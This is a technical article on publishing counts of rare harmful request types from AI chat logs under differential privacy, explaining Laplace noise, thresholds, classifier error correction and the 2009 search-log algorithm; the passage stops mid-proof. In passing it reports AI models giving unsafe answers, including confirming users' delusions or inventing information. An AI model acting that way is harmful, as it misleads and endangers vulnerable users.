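# Publishing Rare Harmful Request Types from Private AI Chat Logs with Noisy Counts and a Threshold

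## Why rare entries in a chat log are hard to publish safely

A company that offers an AI model to the public usually keeps a deployment log of real users' conversations with the model. In some of these conversations, users ask for help with something harmful, such as fraud or self-injury. A classifier or a language model can label each of those conversations with the type of harmful request or unsafe output it contains. Each label and its count form an entry, and the full list of entries is a histogram. Publishing the histogram would show outsiders which harms people seek from the model and how often.

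AI companies have published rates for a few broad kinds of harmful conversation. Outsiders are least likely to have heard of the rare kinds, which are also harder to publish without exposing the people who made the requests. *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2009) proposed a method for search engines that could also work for chat logs. The method adds random noise to each count and publishes only the entries whose noisy count exceeds a threshold.

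Suppose an AI company has 50,000 users in a small country and publishes exact counts of their request types for May. The list includes "writing phishing emails" with a count of 412 and "concealing weight loss from a team doctor" with a count of 1. It contains no names or text from conversations. A rowing coach in that country knows that one athlete on the squad uses the model and missed two weigh-ins in May. The coach learns from the list that somebody asked how to hide weight loss from a team doctor, and will probably conclude that it was the rower. If the coach is right, the list has revealed a private request to one of the people the rower most wanted to keep it from. But the request could have come from a novelist or a worried parent, in which case the coach suspects a rower who never made it.

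Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe a real-world counterpart. An urgent care centre's records for one day may list only a handful of diagnoses, so anyone who saw a neighbour go in that day can narrow the neighbour's diagnosis to those few without knowing which record is the neighbour's. Large counts can also leak information, through what Dwork and Roth call a differencing attack. If the company published 412 phishing requests for the whole country and 411 for everyone outside the rower's club, a reader could subtract and learn that somebody in the club had made a phishing request.

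### The AOL search log release

On about 31 July 2006, the US internet company AOL posted 21,011,340 search queries from 657,426 accounts on a public research site, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), which the US privacy group filed with the Federal Trade Commission. The queries covered March to May of that year. To protect the people in the log, AOL had replaced each user name with a number, but it used the same number for all of an account's queries, so a reader could follow one account for three months. AOL took the files down about a week later. By then other people had copied them to file-sharing networks, and some soon built websites for searching them.

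*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how two New York Times reporters identified an AOL user from her searches. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision and several people with the surname Arnold. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had also searched for "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar", which looked like a record of her own illnesses, but she told the reporters that she routinely looked up medical conditions for her friends.

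The World Privacy Forum identified another person, who was probably a minor, and found matching photographs and videos. It also cited a Washington Post story about a confidential annex to another group's complaint. The annex identified 10 to 15 people.

AOL's chief technology officer left within weeks, and the company fired the researcher who had released the data and that researcher's supervisor (Jesdanun, *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up*, Associated Press, 2006). A class action followed. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2012), AOL admitted no liability but agreed to pay up to $5 million. Class members could claim $50 if they believed in good faith that the files contained their searches, and $100 if a third party had identified them or could. A federal court gave the settlement final approval on 24 May 2013, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court OKs $7.3 Million Class Settlement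 With AOL* (2013).

Korolova and colleagues recount how later attempts to disguise search logs failed. Removing the numbers that link the queries in a session does not help much, because an attacker can use the times of the queries to regroup them. Replacing each word with a code also fails, because an attacker who has another search log can match codes to words by how often each occurs. The underlying problem is that the publisher cannot know what other data an attacker has. Matching a dataset without names to a second dataset is known as a linking attack, and such attacks are older than the AOL case. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney used sex, postcode and date of birth from public voter rolls to find the governor of Massachusetts in medical records without names.

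A histogram of labels reveals far less than AOL's release did, because it doesn't link one person's queries together. But the coach in the example needed only one entry and a little outside knowledge. A publisher therefore needs a guarantee that holds whatever the reader already knows.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee of this kind. Near and Darais (2023) explain in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST, that the chance of any outcome is about the same whether or not you contribute your data. If the coach would have been about as likely to see the same list had the rower never used the model, the coach cannot learn much about the rower from the list.

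The formal version compares two neighbouring logs, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them lacks one person's data. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a log into a publication. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring logs and every set S of possible publications,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Either log can be D, so the bound holds in both directions. The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M, and the log is fixed.

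The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how far a publication can shift anyone's beliefs. Take ε = 1 and, for now, δ = 0. Then e^ε is about 2.72, and a publication that had a 1% chance of appearing without the rower's data can have at most a 2.72% chance with it. If the coach already saw a 10% chance that the rower's request was in the log, the odds were 1 to 9. The publication can multiply those odds by at most 2.72, which raises the chance to about 23%. With ε = 5, the factor is 148, and the chance could rise to 94%. Near and Darais describe ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values between 1 and 20, but experiments have found that the upper end of that range does not always protect people meaningfully.

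The parameter δ (delta) allows for events that the factor e^ε cannot cover. Suppose that δ is one in a million, and let S be all publications that contain the entry about concealing weight loss, which only the rower's conversation produced. Without the rower, the probability of S is zero, and multiplying it by e^ε still gives zero. With the rower, the probability of S can therefore be at most one in a million.

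δ does not limit how bad the rare event can be. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, gives the example of a program that nearly always returns the number 42 but with probability δ returns the entire database. This program satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0. People often describe δ as the probability that something goes wrong, which fits this example. But Desfontaines cautions in *The privacy loss random variable* that this description is a shortcut and not always accurate, because the same δ can also cover milder breaches of the e^ε bound that happen more often.

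δ should be well below 1 divided by the number of users. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues that introduced the definition with δ = 0, describes a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's record in full. Changing one person's data alters the probability of any set of outcomes by at most 1/n, so the procedure meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes someone every time. For a company with a million users, δ = 10⁻⁶ would permit this procedure. At the same company, a procedure that leaked each user's record independently with probability δ would expose, on average, one user per publication at δ = 10⁻⁶ and one user per thousand publications at δ = 10⁻⁹.

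Korolova and colleagues recommend keeping 1/n in mind when choosing δ, though they call it very paranoid to assume that every query in a search log is sensitive. That assumption is much closer to the truth for a list of harmful requests.

### Sensitivity and Laplace noise

To satisfy the definition, a publisher has to add enough noise to each count to hide any one person's contribution. The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity of the published figures, which is the largest change that one person's data can make to them. If each user adds at most 1 to a single count, the sensitivity of that count is 1. For a whole histogram, the changes to all the entries add up, so a user who may contribute up to d labelled items can shift the histogram by up to d in total, however many entries it has.

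Dwork and colleagues showed that it suffices to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

h(y) = (1 / 2b) · e^(−|y|/b).

The curve peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its width depends on the noise scale b, which is also the average absolute error. The standard deviation is about 1.41 times b. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/b), so about 95% of draws lie within 3b of zero.

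Adding one user changes a true count by at most 1, so the noise needed to reach any given published figure also changes by at most 1. Because of the curve's shape, this changes the density by a factor of at most e^(1/b). If the publisher sets b = 1/ε, that factor is e^ε, as the definition requires with δ = 0. For figures with a larger sensitivity, b has to be the sensitivity divided by ε.

With ε = 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1, b is 2, and the published figure will nearly always fall within 6 of the true count. For the 412 phishing requests, this is an error of at most about 1.5%. For the single request about weight loss, the error can be several times the true count, and about three times in ten the noisy count would be negative. The noise is the same size however large the log is, so the relative error is much larger for rare entries than for common ones.

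### Protecting a user or protecting a conversation

The definition refers to one person's data, and a company has to decide what that covers. Under user-level privacy, neighbouring logs differ in everything one user ever typed, while under conversation-level privacy they differ in a single conversation. Conversation-level privacy is a form of NIST's *event-level privacy*, in which neighbouring databases differ in one event, such as a transaction.

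The choice between protecting single conversations and protecting users matters a good deal for harmful requests, because a user may reword a refused request and try again. Suppose one user makes the same rare request in 60 separate conversations. Conversation-level noise with b = 2 hides any one of these conversations well but cannot hide all 60, because the published count will be near 60 when it would have been near zero without this user. The formula's factor of e^ε for one conversation becomes e^(60ε) for sixty, which is about ten trillion at ε = 0.5.

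*Publishing Search Logs* (Götz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues, 2018) protects a search engine user's whole history, though it notes that weaker guarantees could cover one session, one query or one keyword. To protect a whole history, the publisher has to limit each user's influence on the published counts. One way is to count users instead of conversations, so that 60 attempts by one user add only 1 to a label's count. But a user may also appear under many different labels, so the publisher also needs a user cap d, the largest number of labelled items that any one user may contribute.

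Even then, the guarantee covers an account or a browser cookie rather than a person. Götz and colleagues point out that people share accounts and hold several. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that when a service recognises users by cookies, the people who care most about privacy tend to start a fresh private session for each embarrassing visit. The system then counts them as many different users, so it protects them least.

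### When the list of labels gives someone away

If the company chose twenty labels before looking at the log, adding noise would be enough to publish the counts safely. It would publish a noisy count for all twenty, including those nobody had triggered, so a label's presence on the list would reveal nothing about the log. But rare harms seldom fit into twenty labels, and a language model that writes its own labels can produce practically any phrase. The resulting histogram is sparse, meaning that almost all possible labels have a count of zero.

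Adding noise to every possible label then becomes impractical. With a million possible labels and b = 2, noise alone would lift about 3,400 empty entries above a count of 10, and readers could not tell them from real harms. If the set of possible labels has no limit, the company cannot list them all. Methods for sparse histograms therefore handle only the labels that occur in the log. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (Karrer, Kifer and colleagues, 2024) describes these methods as useful for counting items in large or infinite histograms.

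The coach has a similar opportunity even if the company adds noise to the rower's entry. Suppose the company publishes "concealing weight loss from a team doctor, 3.4". The noise hides how many people asked, but the label is on the list only because somebody did. Desfontaines's thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* illustrates the problem with a website's record of its visitors' browsers. If only one visitor used a certain browser, its name appears in the results when that visitor is in the data and is missing otherwise, whatever the noisy counts are. Likewise, the rower's label appears with probability 1 when the rower is in the data and 0 otherwise. No value of ε allows that difference unless δ = 1, which gives no protection.

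The thesis credits Korolova and colleagues with the remedy of dropping every entry whose noisy count falls below a threshold fixed without looking at the data. A label that only one user produced will then almost never be published. It still can be, because a large draw of noise can push a count of 1 over any threshold, whereas a label absent from the log is never published. Any method that publishes only labels found in the log therefore needs a δ greater than zero.

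## Turning conversations into counts

Before adding noise, a company has to turn its deployment log into a list of labels, each with a number. It decides what to count, labels it, limits how much each user can contribute, adds up the labels and divides by a total. It then applies the noise and the threshold to these counts as they stand, so an error at this stage carries through to the publication.

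### Messages, conversations and users

The rate of a behaviour depends on whether we count users, conversations or messages. Suppose that in one week 10,000 users hold 100,000 conversations containing a million messages. Ten of the users ask for phishing emails, in 30 conversations and 60 messages. The rate is then 0.1% of users, 0.03% of conversations or 0.006% of messages. A reader who mistakes one unit for another could be wrong by a factor of nearly 17.

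OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of certain kinds of distress, and gave each estimate in two units:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

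The share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages showing them. One such message in a week is enough to count a user. The two suicide figures are harder to compare, because the share of users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows together would overstate the number of people affected.

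OpenAI warned that these estimates could change significantly as its methods improved. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates. If the October rates still held, about 630,000 users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and about 1.35 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The share of users who trigger a label also depends on the length of the period, because each user has more chances to trigger it in a month than in a week. Weekly and monthly rates are therefore not comparable, even for the same product.

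A company that counts users for the sake of user-level privacy can still label their conversations one at a time.

### Harmful requests and unsafe answers

The shares in the table describe only what users wrote. OpenAI gave only relative changes for ChatGPT's replies, such as an estimated 65% fall in undesired responses about suicide and self-harm. Without a starting rate, nobody outside the company can work out how many of these users received a bad answer. The new model's 91% score on a test of more than 1,000 self-harm conversations can't be used to estimate that number, because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty.

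Models often refuse harmful requests. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the system Anthropic built to study how people use its model Claude. They note that even when a safety classifier misses a harmful request, the user may not have obtained a harmful answer. Models also sometimes give unsafe answers to people who asked for nothing harmful.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied both users and Claude's answers in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on fixed scales from none to severe. Claude's answers had severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076% of conversations, for example because they confirmed a delusion or invented information. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute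 crisis. Neither figure is a rate of misuse, because the screening step also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent.

A rate of unsafe outputs also depends on where in the system the company measures it. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated unsafe outputs as a share of everything the model produced, before any other safeguard acted, and expected the rates in actual use to be lower.

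One label can record both the request and the outcome, such as "phishing email, refused" or "phishing email, answered". Suppose 40 users ask for phishing emails, and the model refuses 36 of them and helps four. Outsiders would probably care most about the four answers, but that entry is also more likely to fall below the threshold. The company could instead count all 40 requests in one entry and the four answers in a second. The total then stays visible even if the second entry is dropped, but each of the four users contributes two items instead of one.

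With combined labels, a user who rewords a refused request may be counted under both "refused" and "answered". The company can avoid this by recording only the worst outcome for each user and request type. It also needs labels for unsafe answers to harmless requests.

### Why one user's labels must not depend on anyone else

Each user's labels must depend only on that user's own conversations. Otherwise, one user joining or leaving could change other users' labels, and the user cap d would not limit how far that user can shift the counts.

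A classifier that the company fixed in advance meets this condition because it labels each conversation from a set list of harms, regardless of what other people typed. A language model that writes its own labels can also meet it if it sees only one user's data at a time, but it may describe similar requests in different words. If it writes "hiding weight loss from a coach" for one user and "concealing weight loss from a team doctor" for another, two similar requests become two entries, each with a count of 1. The company can reduce this problem by mapping every phrase to a standard list it wrote beforehand.

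Ordinary clustering breaks the condition. Clio has a model summarise each conversation, then converts the summaries into points so that similar summaries lie close together. It groups the points with k-means, a standard method that looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the points and the centres of their groups. Every point affects the position of a centre, and the centres determine which group every other point joins.

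When k-means forms the groups, one user can change the counts a lot. Suppose it has to form two groups from 100 conversations at position 0 on a line and another 100 at position 1. The best grouping has 100 conversations in each group. Now a new user adds one conversation at position 20. Adding it to the nearer group would give a total squared distance of about 357. Merging the first 200 conversations and leaving the new conversation in its own group gives only 50, so the best grouping now has counts of 200 and 1. One conversation has changed the two counts by 199 in total, and noise designed to hide a change of 1 would not hide a change of 199.

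Tamkin and colleagues do not claim differential privacy for Clio. They explain that its detailed text descriptions make formal guarantees hard to apply, and they rely on other safeguards, such as minimum group sizes. Some other systems use clustering methods that add their own noise.

Methods other than clustering can also easily break the condition. If the company trains its classifier on the same log, one user's conversations can change the labels on other users' conversations. A rule that flags the riskiest 1% of conversations has the same problem, since a new conversation with a high score can push another user's out of the flagged group. Merging similar labels after looking at which ones occurred also breaks the condition.

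A company may still want to find harms it did not anticipate. It could cluster April's conversations, have staff write a list of labels from the clusters, and use a fixed classifier to count those labels in May. Each user's labels in May would then depend only on that user's own May conversations. But the list would reveal something about April's users, and the noise added to May's counts does not protect them.

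### Limiting each user's contribution

When a user has more labels than the cap d allows, the company needs a rule for choosing which to keep. A random choice is simple but lowers some counts. If d is 3 and a user has eight labels, each label has a 3 in 8 chance of being kept. If 40 users make a rare request and each has eight labels, the count for that request would include only 15 of them on average. Requests made mostly by people who try many harmful things would therefore look rarer than they are.

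The company can instead rank the labels by severity beforehand and keep the d most severe for each user, so that undercounting affects milder harms rather than the worst ones. But the company must not select the labels that are rarest in the log, because that choice depends on other people's data. A larger d loses fewer labels but requires more noise.

### Choosing the denominator

To turn a count into a rate, the company divides it by a total in the same unit. For a count of users, the total must be the number of users active in the same period on the same products and plans.

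Totals often leave out a lot of traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study also excluded temporary chats, employee and enterprise traffic, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's programming interface or its coding tool Codex. Its rates best represent the conversations that were left. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) used messages sent on consumer plans as its total, and noted that this understates use at work and in education. People who want to misuse a model may well choose the excluded routes, for example to send requests automatically or to leave no chat history.

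A rate can also fall without anything becoming safer. Sharma and colleagues found that software development made up about 40% of Claude.ai conversations. If that traffic doubled and everything else stayed the same, the total would grow by 40%. The rate of a harm that never occurs in software development conversations would then fall by about 29%, even though just as many people encountered it. Publishing the total alongside the rates lets readers see when a rate fell because the total grew.

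Social media companies face a similar choice. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that went to content breaking its rules. The share of posts would show less accurately what people saw, since one post may get millions of views and another none. The paper also discusses the share of daily users who saw at least one such post, which is more like OpenAI's weekly share of users.

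The exact number of users changes by 1 when somebody joins, so the company has to add noise to this total as well to keep the formal guarantee. With a million users, an error of a few people hardly affects any rate.

### How false alarms inflate rare harms

A classifier misses some real cases and flags some harmless conversations. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote to its October 2025 figures. The company has to balance precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, against recall, the share of unsafe conversations that its system finds. To get useful recall, it has to accept some false alarms. OpenAI compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

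Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a certain harm, and a classifier detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. In a log of a million conversations, the classifier finds 90 of the 100 real cases and also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900. About 8% of the 1,090 flags are correct. The company would report a rate of 0.109%, almost 11 times the true rate of 0.01%.

Counting users instead of conversations makes this worse. If those million conversations come from 50,000 users with 20 conversations each, a user with no harmful conversations has 20 chances to trigger a false alarm, and a probability of 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, of triggering at least one. The company would wrongly count nearly 1,000 users, although at most 100 of the 50,000, or 0.2%, had made the request. The company therefore cannot use an error rate measured on conversations to correct a count of users.

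The threshold does not remove classifier errors, because it depends on how many users received a label, not on whether the label was right. Suppose a classifier for "poisoning a water supply" reacts to questions about dosing medicine in an aquarium and wrongly flags 400 users. That count would easily pass a threshold of 50, even if nobody had asked about poisoning. In a log ten times as large, the false count would be about 4,000. Meanwhile, the count for another dangerous request that five users really made would fall below the threshold.

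Tamkin and colleagues found such mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, ordinary programming questions about security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. Because false alarms of each kind share a topic, they can accumulate under one label and look like a real pattern of misuse.

### Correcting for known errors

If the company knows how often its classifier errs, it can correct the reported rate. Let θ be the true rate, r the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless cases that it flags. The share of all cases that it flags, p, is then

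p = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the example above, p is 0.109%, f is 0.1% and r is 90%, and the formula gives the true rate of 0.01%. If all detections of a harm are false alarms, p equals f and the corrected rate is zero.

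Lee and colleagues also show that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − r) and too low when it is above that value. For this classifier the value is about 1%, so the uncorrected rate would overstate how often any harm rarer than that occurs.

The correction works only if the company knows f very precisely. If it used 0.09% for f instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would be 0.021%, twice the true rate. If it used 0.11%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. To estimate f, people have to check a sample of harmless conversations and count how many the classifier flags. In a sample of 10,000, they would expect about 10 false alarms, and the standard error would be about 0.03 percentage points, three times the rate of the harm itself. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate of the harm would take about ten million checked conversations.

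Reviewing the flagged conversations takes much less work. Staff who read all 1,090 would find the 90 real cases, and dividing by the detection rate of 90% would give 100. But they would be reading private conversations, most of them harmless. They would also need to know the detection rate, which is hard to measure because the 10 missed cases are among nearly 999,000 unflagged conversations. The company could estimate the rate from test conversations it writes itself, though those may be easier to classify than real ones.

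Dobi and colleagues write that Pinterest, as a rule of thumb, applies the correction formula only once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, f is more than nine tenths of the measured rate. They recommend estimating the errors on a random sample from the same traffic, because a convenience sample may have different error rates. They also tune their labelling instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, because false alarms matter more than missed cases when content is rare.

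Missed cases matter most when the classifier detects only a small share of the true cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and in one deployment it flagged nothing. The study concludes that readers can infer little about the true rate from such a judge's near-zero flag rate. A classifier that cannot recognise a harm reports zero however common the harm is, and the formula cannot correct this because r − f is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small.

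The company can apply the correction after adding the noise, because a calculation that uses only the noisy count and outside information does not weaken the privacy guarantee. It could correct each entry that passes the threshold, publish an uncertainty range with it, and drop any entry whose range includes zero. But the error rates used in the correction have to come from conversations outside the log, such as public or invented ones. If they come from users' own conversations, those users influence the publication in a way that the noise does not cover.

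### Reading clusters as rates

Clusters can reveal harms that nobody put on a list, but Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) advises against publishing their sizes as rates. The appendix accompanied a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR studied conversations through Anthropic Insights, as the system described in the Clio paper is now called. Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the system groups the open-ended answers into clusters.

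The wording of a question can lead Claude to report harms where there are none. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, it will name a fault in every one, however small. Anthropic illustrates this with a made-up question about users' attitudes to running. Claude might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading involves sitting still. In the formula, a question that forces Claude to name a harm has a false-alarm rate near 100%. Anthropic recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select relevant conversations first.

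A selection step also misses some relevant conversations. The screening model that Sharma and colleagues used kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe. If a second classifier then found 90% of the relevant conversations that reached it, the two together would find about 81%.

Cluster descriptions also tend to be exaggerated. Anthropic's instructions to Claude slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude also tends to name a problem. For example, it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". In an earlier check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description, but the check covered only conversation topics. Anthropic cautions against citing it as evidence that judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions are accurate.

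Cluster sizes are unreliable even when the descriptions are fair. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, one topic may be split across several clusters, and the system merges clusters that are too small to release. Anthropic therefore recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters to learn what each category contains. Sharma and colleagues divided the work this way.

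Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. If a user asks for help with a cover letter and then for a forged reference, the conversation may go into a cluster about job applications, leaving the forgery request uncounted. A classifier that can attach several labels to one conversation would record both requests, but each extra label counts towards the user's cap.

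## The 2009 algorithm and why it protects a single user

Once the company has its counts, it has to decide which entries it can publish. Korolova and colleagues faced the same decision with search queries, most of which are rare and some of which contain names or card numbers. Other researchers had already suggested leaving out rare queries, but Korolova and colleagues were the first to work out how high the threshold has to be to meet a formal definition of privacy.

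### The steps of the algorithm

The publisher chooses the user cap d, the noise scales b and b_q, and the threshold K in advance. For a search log, it then takes four steps:

1. Keep each user's first d queries and discard the rest.
2. Count how many times each remaining query occurs.
3. Add Laplace noise with scale b to each count, and select the query if the result exceeds K.
4. For each selected query, add fresh noise with scale b_q to the original count, and publish the query with the result.

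The original version also publishes noisy counts of clicks on search results, which have no equivalent in a list of harms.

An AI company can apply the same steps to labels. It keeps up to d labels for each user, counts how often each label appears across users, and adds noise with scale b to each count. If the noisy count exceeds K, the company publishes the label with a fresh noisy count. It can choose each user's d labels by taking the first d, picking at random, or using a severity ranking fixed beforehand.

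The company could also skip step 4 and publish the noisy counts it already has. This would lower ε, but the published counts would be too high on average.

The original algorithm counts occurrences, so a user who types the same query five times can add 5 to its count. *Synopsis Of A Search Log That Respects User Privacy* (Kenthapadi, Korolova and colleagues, 2010), a patent application for the method, mentions the option of counting each user only once per query. This stops one user from pushing a rare query over the threshold by entering it repeatedly.

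Suppose the company with 50,000 users keeps one label per user (d = 1) and sets b = b_q = 2 and K = 30. It will practically always publish the entry for phishing emails, which has a count of 412. The rower's label has a count of 1, so it appears only if the noise exceeds 29, which happens about once in four million publications.

### The guarantee

Without the term for clicks, the theorem of Korolova and colleagues states that the algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

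ε = d · ln α + d / b_q

δ = (d / 2) · exp((d − K) / b),

where K must be at least d and

α = max( e^(1/b), 1 + 1 / (2e^((K−1)/b) − 1) ).

The term d · ln α is the privacy loss from choosing which labels to publish, and d / b_q is the privacy loss from publishing their counts. Except in the rare failures that δ covers, α limits how much one extra item can change the probability of any particular selection.

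In practice α equals e^(1/b), because the other expression is larger only if the chance of selecting a label with a count of 1 exceeds 1 − e^(−1/b). This limit is 39% for b = 2 and about 1% for b = 100, and any sensible threshold keeps the chance far below it. So ε is d/b + d/b_q. In the example, ε is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and δ is ½ · exp(−14.5), or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

### The proof for one label per user

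Let D₁ be the log without a certain user and D₂ the same log with that user's one label added. The algorithm draws separate noise for every label, and all the other labels have the same counts in both logs, so their chances of selection are also the same. These chances cancel out when we divide the probability of a given selection under D₁ by its probability under D₂, so the ratio depends only on the user's own label.

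The chance of selecting that label depends on how many other users have it. With b = 2 and K = 30, the chances are:

| Other users with the label | Chance of selection without the user | Chance of selection with the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000025% |
| 10 | 0.0023% | 0.0037% |
| 29 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 99.66% | 99.80% |

Suppose first that at least one other user has the label. Adding the user raises the count by 1, so the noise needed to pass the threshold falls by 1. For Laplace noise, the chance of exceeding a positive value t is ½ · e^(−t/b), so lowering t by 1 multiplies the chance by e^(1/b), which is 1.65 for b = 2. The chance of selection rises by this factor in the rows for 10 and 29 other users. With 40 other users, the chance of selection hardly changes, but the chance of suppression falls from 0.34% to 0.20%, again by a factor of 1.65.

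The chance that the label is selected and the chance that it is left out each change by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Any set of possible selections splits into those that include the label and those that leave it out. The probability of each part changes by at most this factor, so the probability of the whole set does too. The noise alone gives the guarantee here, so δ is not needed.

Now suppose that nobody else has the label. The algorithm cannot select it from D₁, because the label does not occur there. From D₂ it selects the label with probability

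δ₁ = Pr[1 + noise > K] = ½ · exp((1 − K) / b).

No factor can turn zero into δ₁, so δ has to cover this event.

Selections that leave out the label are slightly less likely under D₂, by a factor of 1 − δ₁. The ratio in the other direction is 1 / (1 − δ₁), which is the second expression in the formula for α, written differently. For any set S of selections, this gives

Pr[D₂ gives S] ≤ (1 − δ₁) · Pr[D₁ gives S] + δ₁,

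and so the definition holds.

The coach therefore learns almost nothing from a list that does not mention weight loss. If only the rower could have produced the label, its absence changes the odds that the rower made the request by less than one part in a million. The rower's remaining risk is the one-in-four-million chance that the label appears. δ is the main concern for a unique label, while ε matters more for users whose labels other people share.

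Reading δ as the probability of a failure works well for this algorithm with d = 1, because δ is exactly the chance that a label unique to one user passes the threshold. According to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, this shortcut really belongs to a different definition.

### Users with several labels

One could try to extend the proof to larger d by adding the user's items one at a time and applying the result for d = 1 at each step. But every step multiplies the δ from earlier steps by α before adding another δ₁. After d steps, the total is

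δ₁ · (α^d − 1) / (α − 1).

Korolova and colleagues reject this approach because the total can soon exceed 1, which makes the guarantee meaningless. With b = 2 and K = 30, the total exceeds 1 at d = 30.

The proof separates the user's labels into labels that other users share and labels unique to this user. The algorithm can reveal a unique label only by selecting it, and the chance of selecting at least one is no more than the sum of the individual chances, which is δ with no extra factor. For selections that contain none of the unique labels, each item changes the probability by a factor of at most α, so d items change it by a factor of at most α^d.

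The theorem's δ is still larger than it needs to be. It allows for d unique labels that each occur d times, although a user with d items cannot produce more than d occurrences in total. Whenever α equals e^(1/b), the theorem's δ is at least as large as the one from the step-by-step approach, so the more careful proof brings no improvement in this form. For d = 20, b = 8.69 and K = 140, one of the paper's own settings, the theorem gives about 10⁻⁵ and the step-by-step approach about 4 × 10⁻⁶. The privacy guarantee is valid with either value.

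It does bring a gain if the company counts each user at most once per label. A unique label then always has a count of 1, and summing the chances gives

δ = (d / 2) · exp((1 − K) / b).

For the same setting, this is about 10⁻⁶, a ninth of the theorem's value. *A Unifying Privacy Analysis Framework for Unknown Domain Algorithms in Differential Privacy* (Rogers, 2023) derives the same δ by comparing the real algorithm with a hypothetical one that is given both logs and handles only the labels they share. The hypothetical algorithm has δ = 0, and it behaves exactly like the real one unless the real one selects a label found in only one log.

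The company still has to publish the counts. Korolova and colleagues state that this step adds d / b_q to ε and nothing to δ, but they omit the proof for lack of space. A short proof follows. If both logs could produce a selection, the user changes the selected counts by at most d in total, so the fresh noise multiplies the α^d from the selection step by at most e^(d/b_q). The δ already covers every selection that contains a unique label, whatever counts are published with it.

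All of this assumes that a computer can draw noise with unlimited precision. *Differential Privacy on Finite Computers* (Balcer and Vadhan, 2018) reports that Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that common implementations of Laplace noise are open to attack. Rounding makes some results impossible for one log but possible for its neighbour, so the last digits of a published count can reveal which log produced it. The paper gives a version of the 2009 method that uses whole-number noise instead.

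### Why δ cannot be zero

The algorithm needs a δ above zero because it never invents labels. Raising the threshold does not change this, and neither does another kind of noise. Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially private partition selection*, consider any rule that publishes a label with probability π(n) when n users have it. If the rule never invents labels, π(0) is 0. Differential privacy also requires that

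π(n + 1) ≤ e^ε · π(n) + δ.

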